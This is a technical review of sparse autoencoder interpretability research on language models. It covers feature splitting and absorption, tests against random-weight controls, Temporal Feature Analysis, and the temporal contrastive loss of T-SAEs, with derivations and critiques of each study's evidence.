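Real dictionaries contain features much like the combined ones in the example. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting.

Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. They suggest treating such features as a family with two dimensions, where each member pairs one context with one token. In smaller dictionaries, the same family often appears as features for a context alone or a token alone. Their smallest dictionaries had many features that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Their explanation is that the model has many features for "P" in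 different contexts, which a small dictionary can't tell apart. So a larger dictionary may just add a context to each word feature, rather than replace word features with features for subjects.

These narrow features can still carry information about the subject. The feature for "the" in general mathematical prose raises the probability of "denominator" and "theorem", the one for machine learning texts favours "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for abstract algebra favours "quotient" and "subgroup". The model predicts different words after "the" in each subject, so an accurate dictionary might need to distinguish these cases.

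This makes it hard to tell whether the sparsity rule creates combined features or only finds them. Bricken and colleagues studied a part of the model that is well suited to combining a token with its context, so the model may compute many of these features itself. It is well established that combined features exist and that larger dictionaries contain more of them. To show that sparsity can create them, researchers need data whose true features they know.

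### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built such data with four known features, each with a direction perpendicular to the others in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The SAE's entry for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and its entry for feature 1 pointed in the combined direction of both.

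They also proved that this lowers the loss. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. The degree of absorption, $\delta$, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, while the sparsity penalty for the two features is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In the experiment, the general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, so $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption. In the proof, the combined direction can be longer than the others. If all directions must have length 1, as in the topic example, the penalty with complete absorption is about 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption.

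Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE at layer 3 has a feature that responds to most tokens starting with S, but "short" activates its own feature instead. Removing the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. But when the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the "short" feature carried information that seemed to belong to the general feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

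Their tests used first letters, so applying the result to subjects is an inference. "Chlorophyll" nearly always indicates plant biology, so a plant biology feature might fail to fire on it and on other words most typical of the subject. Absorption doesn't require a perfect link. In the artificial data, partial absorption still occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. But "the" doesn't imply any subject, so absorption can't explain the features for "the". The saving from combined features could explain them, because it applies whenever a word and a subject appear together, even if neither implies the other.

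### Is the model itself shallow?

These explanations assume that activations contain information about subjects which the SAE fails to isolate. Bhalla and colleagues find it more plausible that the methods are inadequate than that language models don't encode deep semantic structure and mainly predict the next token from surface patterns. A milder alternative is that the model represents subjects, but features for words accurately describe another part of its computation. Cho and colleagues' removal experiments support this for some single-word features.

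Features for single tokens can appear even when a model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and this didn't change in later layers, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

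Bricken and colleagues saw something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE still found features for tokens such as "span" and "file", but they could make little sense of the other features. The input and the model's basic structure are enough to produce a single-token feature, so such a feature is weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

The trend in the trained models suggests that they represent more than words. But a feature can respond to many tokens without being semantic, as a feature for plural nouns does. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Its features also responded to many tokens, even though the vectors had no meaning.

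Another way to test whether features come from the model or from SAE training is to remove a group of them from the activations and see whether a new SAE learns them again. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) did this for "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected these were a by-product of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma-2-2B, a new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the same number of other features didn't have this effect. The dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the activations.

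Some dense features are shallow. In early layers, some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In the last layer, others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. In the middle layers, though, some pairs of features stay active over long stretches of text, and which member is active often changes with the topic. A pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

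Sun and colleagues then pushed the model towards one or the other feature of each pair and used a judge model to classify which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the layer 12 pair, the verdict was unsure in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. The pair seems to track an idea within the current passage rather than the same subject across texts, which is closer to passage identity than to a semantic feature like plant biology.

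These results are evidence against the strongest claims on both sides. Activations in the middle of the model contain information that lasts longer than a word, and an ordinary SAE can find some of it. The results are weaker evidence about single-word features, which are mostly not dense. Sun and colleagues also explained fewer than half of the dense features. Repeating their experiment with single-word features would be difficult, because a layer can have hundreds of them, and removing that many directions would remove much other information.

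### What probes can and cannot settle

A probe that reads the whole activation tests more directly whether the model represents a subject than one that reads a few SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues trained both kinds. If a probe on the whole activation can identify the subject of passages it hasn't seen, then the model's activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

Comparing probes with features can also show what an SAE has missed. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests, none of the GemmaScope SAEs had features that matched the accuracy of probes on the raw activations. The activations contained the information, so the shortfall came from the SAEs. However, a first letter is a shallow property, so the result doesn't show that SAEs lose information about a text's subject in the same way.

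A probe that successfully predicts a passage's subject might also depend on particular words. It could learn that "enzyme" and "mitosis" indicate biology, and attention can carry traces of such words to later tokens. The probe could then be accurate even if the model only kept a record of recent vocabulary. A stricter test would use new passages on the same subject that avoid the words that indicated it in the training examples.

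As with sparse probes, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information or which features an SAE ought to find. A probe on Gemma-2-2B can combine all 2,304 entries of an activation in whatever way best fits the labels. That combination may be a direction the model uses as a unit, or a mixture of many weaker signals that no sparse dictionary would represent with one feature.

A more informative comparison keeps the activations fixed and changes only how the SAE learns. If a new training loss then produces features for subjects, the activations already contained that information and the old loss failed to isolate it. The lookup table and the T-SAE both make this kind of comparison. The T-SAE drops the assumption that neighbouring tokens are unrelated.

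## What does a standard dictionary assume about time, and how does language differ?

A textbook chapter on photosynthesis stays on plant biology for pages, while nouns, verbs and prepositions alternate within every sentence. Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues (2004), in *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, used this difference to separate subject matter from grammar without any labels. Their statistical model generates a document in four steps:

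1. The document gets a fixed mixture of topics, such as 80% biology and 20% farming.
2. At each word, the model draws a topic from that mixture.
3. It also draws a word class, with probabilities that depend on the class of the previous word.
4. One class is for content words. If the model draws it, the word comes from the topic's vocabulary. Otherwise the word comes from the class's own vocabulary, such as a list of prepositions, and the topic has no effect.

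Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model to about 13 million words of general and educational text, with 200 topics and 20 classes. One topic began with "blood", "heart" and "pressure", and another with "forest" and "trees". The classes contained prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs. They also ran a version without the grammatical classes. Its topics had to account for nearly every word, and "the" came first in eight of the nine topics they print. Topics became clean only once another component accounted for grammar, much as Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table relieved SAE features of reconstructing single tokens.

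The model only partly supports the idea that meaning changes slowly. The mixture of topics stays constant throughout a document, but the model draws each word's topic independently, so neighbouring content words are no more likely to share a topic than words at opposite ends of the document. If a document is half biology and half farming, two neighbouring content words share a topic only half the time.

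Which words this model treats as grammatical also depends on the collection. In 1,713 papers from a machine learning conference, it put "model", "algorithm" and "network" in the grammatical classes because papers on every topic use them. It gives function words no topic, whereas a language model's activation at "the" can carry one. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found separate features for "the" in different subjects. In this respect, activations are closer to the later model in Boyd-Graber and Blei's *Syntactic Topic Models*, where each word has to fit both the document's topics and its place in the sentence.

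### Slow signals in vision

Vision researchers had a similar idea earlier. As a dog walks across a video, individual pixels change quickly, but whether a dog is in view changes slowly. A network trained to extract slowly changing quantities might learn to recognise objects without labels. Wiskott (2003) traces this approach to the early 1990s and notes that Geoffrey Hinton described it in 1989.

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned the idea into a method that is guaranteed to find the best solution within a chosen family of functions. Given an input signal $\mathbf{x}(t)$, it looks for functions $g_j$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(\mathbf{x}(t))$ change as little as possible:

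$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle \quad \text{with } \langle y_j \rangle = 0,\ \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1,\ \langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0 \text{ for } i < j$$

The angle brackets denote averages over time, and $\dot{y}_j$ is the rate of change of $y_j$. Without the condition on $\langle y_j^2 \rangle$, the best output would be a constant that carries no information. The last condition prevents all the functions from extracting the same quantity. Each output depends only on the input at the same moment, so the method can't produce a slow output just by averaging over the past.

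The same network learned to recognise simple one-dimensional objects regardless of their position, size, rotation or contrast, and which of these it learned to ignore depended only on the training signal. It did worse when it had to ignore several at once. Slowness therefore picks out whatever stays constant in the training data, which is an object's identity only if the data keep the object fixed while other things vary.

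Time-contrastive learning, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a signal into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each moment came from. On text, this task would reward the network for learning anything that distinguishes one passage from another, including passage identity as well as subject.

### Independence over time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that ordinary SAEs assume the opposite of slowness, namely that the features at different tokens are unrelated. Researchers don't choose this assumption when they train an SAE. It follows from the form of the loss, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

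$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{f}_t \rVert_1$$

Lubana and colleagues interpret training as a search for the most probable features given the activations. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to $P(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{f})\,P(\mathbf{f})$. The second factor is the prior, which is how probable a set of feature strengths is before anyone looks at the activations. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

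$$-\log P(\mathbf{f} \mid \mathbf{x}) = -\log P(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{f}) - \log P(\mathbf{f}) + \text{constant}$$

This has the same shape as the loss. The first term on the right matches the squared error if the reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution. The second term must then match the sparsity penalty, and this determines the prior:

$$P(\mathbf{f}_1, \dots, \mathbf{f}_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t} \lVert \mathbf{f}_t \rVert_1\Big) = \prod_{t} \exp\big(-\lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}_t \rVert_1\big)$$

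The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each token. A probability that factors this way describes independent events. Every factor has the same form, so the prior is the same at every position in the text.

Suppose a plant biology feature is active with strength 1 at four tokens in a row, giving a penalty of $4\lambda$. If four unrelated features each fire once with strength 1 instead, the penalty is also $4\lambda$, so both patterns are equally likely under the prior. Shuffling the order of a text's token activations would leave the loss unchanged.

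Lubana and colleagues extend the proof to TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. For BatchTopK the result is only approximate, because the tokens in a batch share a fixed total number of active features. This links the tokens only weakly when the batch is large, and the link doesn't depend on their order.

A trained SAE's features can still be related from one token to the next, because the encoder computes them from the activations, and similar activations usually produce similar features. For example, some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues found in ordinary SAEs stay active over long stretches of text. The prior matters most when several descriptions fit the activations equally well, as separate and combined features did in the earlier example with 10 topics and 100 tokens.

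### Switching between features

Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE allowed too few active features switches features between nearby activations. Suppose the activations around some point vary in $m$ independent directions, and the SAE can use only $K$ features at a time, with $K$ less than $m$. As long as the same $K$ features are active, the reconstruction can vary in at most $K$ directions and misses some of the variation, so an accurate SAE must use different features in different parts of the region.

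In a made-up example, activations have two dimensions and only one feature can be active for each. A feature along (1, 1) rebuilds the activation (1, 1) exactly, but a second feature along (1, 1.2) rebuilds the activation (1, 1.2) better. The two activations then share no active feature, even though their cosine similarity is 0.996. If two features could be active at once, features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) could rebuild both activations, and only the second feature's strength would change, from 1 to 1.2.

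This could explain why SAE features sometimes flicker on and off while the text continues on the same subject. But the proof requires a low reconstruction error. In the example, using the first feature for both activations would leave less than 1% of the second activation's squared length unexplained. The standard SAEs that Lubana and colleagues trained left 21–40% of the variance unexplained, so they could often leave small differences unreconstructed instead of switching features.

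Lubana and colleagues suggest that this mismatch also helps explain feature splitting. It can't be the only cause of such problems, because Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data with no order in time, where treating the examples as independent was correct.

### Measurements on real activations

The assumption that activations are independent and identically distributed fails if activations at different tokens are related or if their distribution changes along the text. Lubana and colleagues tested for both in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code.

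They first measured how widely activations spread at each position. They took the activations at position $t$ in many texts, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and inverted the average square:

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \cos^2\!\big(\mathbf{x}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{x}_t^{(j)}\big) \text{ over pairs of texts}}$$

If the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d(t)$ is about $k$. In both models, $d(t)$ rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when the tokens within each text were shuffled. The activations are therefore not identically distributed over time.

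The absolute values are harder to interpret. For Gemma-2-2B on web text, one plot in the later version by Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) shows values between about 90 and 120, and another shows values between about 6 and 10.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts, so an SAE needs more features for them. Their measure, $d(t)$, doesn't establish this, because it compares different texts. Suppose each text is about exactly one of 100 subjects, and the subjects have perpendicular directions. Then $d(t)$ is about 100, although one feature is enough for any single activation. A rise in $d(t)$ could mean that each activation holds more information, or only that texts become easier to tell apart as they go on. $d(t)$ also differs from the $m$ in the switching proof, which describes variation around a single point.

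The second measurement compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier in the same text. The similarity depended on position in the text as well as distance. The control replaced the similarity at each distance with its average over all positions. This makes it the same at every position by construction, so it only illustrates what a process without drift would look like.

Third, Lubana and colleagues measured how much of an activation its context can explain. They computed the weighted sum of all earlier tokens' activations, with positive or negative weights, that came closest to the current activation. With 500 tokens of context, this sum explained up to 80% of the variance.

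The 80% figure needs a baseline. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% of it (500/2,304). Lubana and colleagues plot a random baseline like this, and the real context does much better. But a language model's activations are concentrated in some directions whatever the text. A stricter comparison would use 500 activations from an unrelated text, which would show how much of the 80% comes from this particular context. Calling this share "predictable" is also generous, because the method uses the current activation to choose the 500 weights and doesn't forecast it from the past alone.

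Even with these reservations, the activations clearly violate the prior. If features at different tokens were independent, an accurate reconstruction built from them would also be independent across tokens.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues then built a method that allows for these connections, called Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA). The 2026 version calls it a "Temporal SAE", but it is a different method from Bhalla and colleagues' T-SAE. TFA splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

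$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\mathbf{f}_t^{\,\text{pred}} + \mathbf{f}_t^{\,\text{new}}), \qquad \mathbf{f}_t^{\,\text{new}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_t - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}_t^{\,\text{pred}})\big)$$

TFA finds the predictable part with its own attention layer. The layer compares the current activation with every earlier one and averages the earlier activations in feature space, giving better matches more weight. TFA then subtracts this part from the activation and describes the remainder, the novel part, with an ordinary sparse code, using TopK or BatchTopK. The sparsity limit applies only to the novel part, so any number of entries can be active in the predictable part. Both parts share one dictionary.

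The earlier example, in which each activation was the sum of a topic with strength 1 and a token with strength 3, shows why this might help. Averaging 90 activations that share a topic but have different tokens keeps the topic at strength 1 and shrinks each token to 3/90, so the token parts have a combined squared length of only 0.1. If TFA subtracts this average from the current activation, it leaves almost purely the current token, and a feature that combines topic and token no longer has an advantage.

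Real attention doesn't have to average evenly. The current activation determines the weights, so at "plants" the layer can give most of the weight to an earlier "plants" and copy the word's identity into the predictable part. TFA still assumes independence, but only for the novel part, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold either.

They trained TFA and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the fraction of variance each one explained. The "prediction only" column is for a version of TFA trained separately without the novel part.

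| Text | BatchTopK SAE | TFA | TFA's predictable part | TFA's novel part | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Web pages | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

TFA reconstructs about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, even though it has access to earlier tokens and a part without a sparsity limit. The predictable part makes up 74–81% of the reconstruction by vector length, which Lubana and colleagues compare with the 80% from their third measurement. But the 80% was a share of variance, and the predictable part accounts for only 11–17% of variance. They explain that this part captures the slowly changing average level of the activations, while variance reflects changes from token to token. Some of this average level may be a constant that all texts share, which would add to the length without carrying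 information about the context.

The predictable part is also hard to read as a list of features. In an analysis of TFA's dictionary, about 2,000 entries contributed to the predictable part and about 8,000 contributed mainly to the novel part. The predictable codes vary along only 20 to 30 effective directions, so the 2,000 entries don't act as separate concepts. Lubana and colleagues use the novel part for labelling features. Their examples include features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, which resemble GemmaScope features on the same themes.

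TFA works better in some models and layers than in others. With Llama, the novel part often dominated during training until the researchers switched it from TopK to BatchTopK. Even after that change, the predictable part did not dominate in a layer about 81% of the way through the model. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context as the model prepares its next token, and that standard SAEs may make the right assumption there.

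### Stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

The tests of TFA compare its two parts with standard SAEs. In the first test, Lubana and colleagues split the activations of a story into slow and fast components by frequency, as an audio engineer separates bass from treble. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in each code matched the pattern in each component.

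For the second, they used UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a picture, to draw each code's path through a story and through a dialogue. They measured the path's tortuosity, which is lower for smoother paths.

| Measure | Raw activations | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | TFA, novel | TFA, predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with slow component | – | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
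| Match with fast component | – | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Tortuosity, one story | 76.9 | 108.6 | 86.9 | 1,069 | 98.2 | 2.8 |
| Tortuosity, one dialogue | 24.8 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 2.0 |

The two parts of TFA separate slow from fast information much more clearly than standard SAEs do, though standard SAEs also capture some of the slow information. Their paths are jagged, but so are those of the raw activations, and in the dialogue the BatchTopK SAE's path is barely more jagged than that of the activations. The smooth path of TFA's predictable part is also partly to be expected, because a weighted average over earlier tokens usually changes slowly, whatever those tokens contain.

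The story test adds evidence of a token bias. In a short story about a baby who finds a case of jewels, the features of standard SAEs placed uses of "and" from different points in the plot close together. Clustering those features grouped tokens mainly by word, while clustering the predictable part produced groups that roughly followed the events of the story.

Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and mark where each event began and ended. They then measured the average cosine similarity between the codes of tokens from the same event and between those of tokens from different events. For the predictable part, the average appears to be 0.56 within events and −0.04 across them. (A table in the 2026 version labels these values as the novel part's, but the text attributes the high similarity to the predictable part.) For the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the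 averages were 0.12–0.13 within events and 0.01–0.02 across them, and for the ReLU SAE they were about 0.3 and 0.2.

The standard SAEs show only a small difference, so the gap is large. But tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, and in the example story the event changes when a girl who has been looking at the stars starts to write Python code. Features that tracked only recent vocabulary could detect that change. A running average of ordinary SAE features would therefore be a more informative baseline than single-token features.

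The next test used garden-path sentences, which mislead readers at first. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun, but it is the verb, and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 controls that avoid the confusion, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and computed the similarity between these averages.

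They expected a code that represents the grammar well to give similar results for both types of sentence, with the verb closer to the object than to the subject. The predictable part did this, with a verb-subject similarity of 0.47 in one set and 0.44 in the other, and a verb-object similarity of 0.85 and 0.79. In the BatchTopK SAE, the verb-subject similarity was 0.05 in one set and 0.44 in the other, while the verb-object similarity was 0.77 in both.

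This is weak evidence that the predictable part contains the correct parse. A code that ignores the ambiguity could give the same result for both types of sentence. The model also reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't yet reflect "the boat". The difference in the BatchTopK SAE might be accurate, since "old" and "sailors" lead a reader to expect different words.

In another test, Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token sequence that moved at random between neighbouring squares. Earlier research found that models can infer such a grid from the sequence alone. A two-dimensional plot of the predictable part reproduced the grid clearly, while the standard SAEs and the novel part showed it only partially.

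The researchers also edited the model's final activation to match a different square. Edits using the predictable part changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine squares. None of the standard SAEs allowed this, though two of the four squares also responded to an edit of the novel part. Of these tests, only this one changes the model's behaviour, so it is the best evidence that the model uses some of the information in the predictable part.

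Lubana and colleagues ran the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, through a chat version of Gemma-2-2B, although they had trained TFA on the base model. Only the predictable part of the activations clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and it also arranged them from early to late.

### Does slow mean semantic?

Evidence that tokens depend on context rules out one assumption about features but doesn't establish what should replace it. The T-SAE relies on the stronger claim that meaning persists across neighbouring tokens in a way that grammar does not.

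Several of TFA's results suggest that the information that changes slowly in a text is often not its subject. In the dialogues, the clearest patterns in the predictable part were who was speaking and how far the conversation had gone. Both change slowly, but neither shows what the conversation is about. In the grid test, the researchers assigned words to squares at random, so the predictable part reflected relationships that existed only in that sequence, which is closer to passage identity than to a subject. Language, writing style and file format also tend to stay constant throughout a text.

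Meaning can also change quickly. A single token such as "not" can reverse a claim, and a mention of chlorophyll in a crime story brings in plant biology for only a moment. TFA would probably assign much of this to the novel part, which also contains its features for optimism and manipulation. If so, a method that looked for meaning only in the slow part would miss these features.

A text can stay on one subject without the model keeping a feature for that subject active throughout. Through attention, a language model can look up information at earlier tokens when needed, so it doesn't have to copy the subject into every activation. A plant biology feature that fires on only some tokens of a plant biology text might therefore describe the model correctly. In that case, forcing the feature to stay active would make it easier to interpret but less faithful to the model's computation.

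The tests on stories and ambiguous sentences compare tokens within a single text, where it is hard to tell whether tokens are alike because they share a subject or because they come from the same passage. To show that the slow, predictable part is semantic, researchers would need pairs of texts on the same subject with different wording and style, and other pairs that share a style but differ in subject. If this part follows meaning, it should be more alike in the first kind of pair than in the second.

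## How does the temporal contrastive loss work?

A T-SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE and differs only in its training. An extra loss term compares the features at one token with those at the token before it, and rewards similarity between them in part of the dictionary. The trained T-SAE still computes its features from a single token's activation, while TFA also uses all the earlier ones. A T-SAE feature can therefore stay active throughout a passage only if the model's activation at each token contains the information that the feature needs.

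### Slow and fast variables

Bhalla and colleagues begin with a simple account of how a speaker produces text, an idea that had already appeared in the workshop paper *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*. Each new token depends on the text so far and on two sets of hidden variables. The high-level variables, $\mathbf{h}_t$, include the subject and what the speaker intends. The low-level variables, $\mathbf{l}_t$, concern the particular token, such as a word's grammatical gender. A language model reading the text then produces an activation that contains both:

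$$\mathbf{x}_t = g(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{l}_t)$$

The function $g$ is invertible, so in principle the activation is enough to recover both sets of variables. In this account, high-level variables are those that don't depend on the specific token, so they include style and intended audience as well as meaning.

The method rests on two assumptions about these variables. Temporal consistency means that $\mathbf{h}_t$ is nearly the same at any two tokens of one sequence. The hierarchy assumption is that the high-level variables alone nearly determine the activation:

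$$\lVert g(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{0}) - \mathbf{x}_t \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The low-level variables account for the remaining error, which is at most $\epsilon$. In the preprint, Bhalla and colleagues also assume that the high-level and low-level contributions add together, but the conference version omits this condition. Neither version gives a value for $\epsilon$.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose that $\mathbf{h}$ is exactly the same at tokens $t$ and $t'$. Both activations then lie within $\epsilon$ of the same point, $g(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{0})$, so by the triangle inequality

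$$\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t'} \rVert \le 2\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, all the activations in a passage must be nearly identical. But Dooms and Wilhelm found that an activation often resembles the one its token produces on its own, so two neighbouring words can have quite different activations. This means that either $\epsilon$ is large, and the high-level variables don't come close to determining the activation, or $\mathbf{h}_t$ changes from word to word. The assumptions are better read as something to train towards than as a description of language models.

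### High-level and low-level features

The T-SAE divides its dictionary before training starts. In the main experiments, the first 20% of the features (roughly 3,300 of 16,000) are high-level and the rest are low-level. Both groups share the BatchTopK limit of 20 active features per token on average, so using more features from one group leaves room for fewer from the other.

The first part of the loss is a Matryoshka loss with two levels:

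$$\mathcal{L}_H = \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - (W_{\text{dec}}^{0:h}\,\mathbf{f}_{0:h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - (W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of high-level features. $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the error from reconstructing the activation with only these features, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ is the error from using the whole dictionary. The low-level features affect only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$, so they learn to reconstruct what the high-level features miss.

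The formulas printed in the paper put the decoder bias outside the brackets, which adds it to the error instead of the reconstruction. An SAE trained on these formulas would learn the negative of the correct bias. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper defines the reconstruction with the bias in the right place.

The labels "high-level" and "low-level" describe how the features were trained, not what they represent. A low-level feature can stay active over a whole passage. Bhalla and colleagues list 29 T-SAE features for steering. If the feature numbers follow the order in the formulas, seven of these are low-level, including the ones labelled "psychological concepts", "vaccines" and "metastasis and related disease concepts". *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* argues more generally that a fixed division builds the researchers' expectations into the features. Bhalla and colleagues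 acknowledge that they tried only one division, and suggest that future versions could have separate groups for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens.

### Matching each token to its neighbour

The contrastive loss applies only to the high-level features. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, and researchers shuffle the pairs so that a batch mixes many texts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features at the later token of pair $i$ and those at the earlier token of pair $j$. The loss is

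$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Both sums describe a matching task. In the first, we have a later token and must pick out its true neighbour from the $N$ earlier tokens in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking correctly if each candidate's chance is proportional to $e$ raised to its similarity. The second sum reverses the task, starting from an earlier token and looking for the later one. (In the preprint, the second sum is a copy of the first with the letters exchanged. The formula above follows the conference version.)

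The full training loss, averaged over the batch, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_H + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$, plus the usual small term that revives inactive features.

The wrong candidates in the matching task are called negatives. Without them, the easiest way to make neighbouring tokens similar would be to give every token in every text the same high-level features, which Bhalla and colleagues call smoothness collapse. With negatives, identical features would make the true neighbour no more similar than any other candidate, so matching would be no better than chance. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a later study that uses T-SAEs, also says negatives are included to avoid this collapse.

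In a made-up example, a batch has one pair of neighbouring tokens from a passage on photosynthesis, one from a court ruling and one from a bread recipe. If each token has the same high-level features as its neighbour and shares none with the other passages, its similarity is 1 with its neighbour and 0 with the other two candidates. The probability of a correct match is $e/(e + 1 + 1)$, or about 0.58, and the loss is $-\log 0.58$, or about 0.55. The table compares this with three other cases.

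| High-level features | Similarity to neighbour | Similarity to other passages | Loss in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per passage | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| One per passage, plus one that is always active | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| The same features everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| A different feature for every token | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

The last two rows both have a loss of log 3, the same as guessing among three candidates. Features that never change and features that change at every token are equally useless for matching. An always-active feature also raises the loss, because it makes the other passages look more similar without improving the match with the neighbour. To lower the loss, a feature has to persist within a passage and differ between passages.

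Shuffling is therefore important to the method. If a batch consisted of long stretches of text, many of a token's negatives would come from the same passage, and the loss would push apart features that ought to be similar. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the T-SAE for a comparison in *Beyond Token Scale*, and it may have this problem. In their formula, all adjacent pairs in a batch serve as negatives for one another, and their training text comes in chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. If whole chunks enter the batch together, a feature that stays active throughout a chunk makes the matching task harder.

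### Why a temperature matters

The difference between the best and the collapsed case in the example is 1.10 − 0.55 = 0.55. It grows with the size of the batch, but only up to a limit. With $N$ pairs, perfect matching gives a loss of $\log(1 + (N-1)/e)$ and identical features give $\log N$. The gap is

$$\log N - \log\Big(1 + \frac{N-1}{e}\Big) = 1 - \log\Big(1 + \frac{e-1}{N}\Big)$$

The last logarithm is positive, so the gap is always less than 1. It is 0.98 with 100 pairs and 0.998 with 1,000. Larger batches add negatives but hardly increase the reward for avoiding collapse.

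The limit exists because the strengths of SAE features are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two sets of features can't fall below 0. In an ordinary neural network, vectors can point in opposite directions, and contrastive training can push the similarity of a negative pair down towards −1. Bhalla and colleagues mention this difference in an appendix and suggest that another loss might suit SAEs better.

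The alternative they sketch replaces the exponentials and logarithms with linear approximations. Their derivation contains some slips, but carrying it out correctly gives, for one direction and apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

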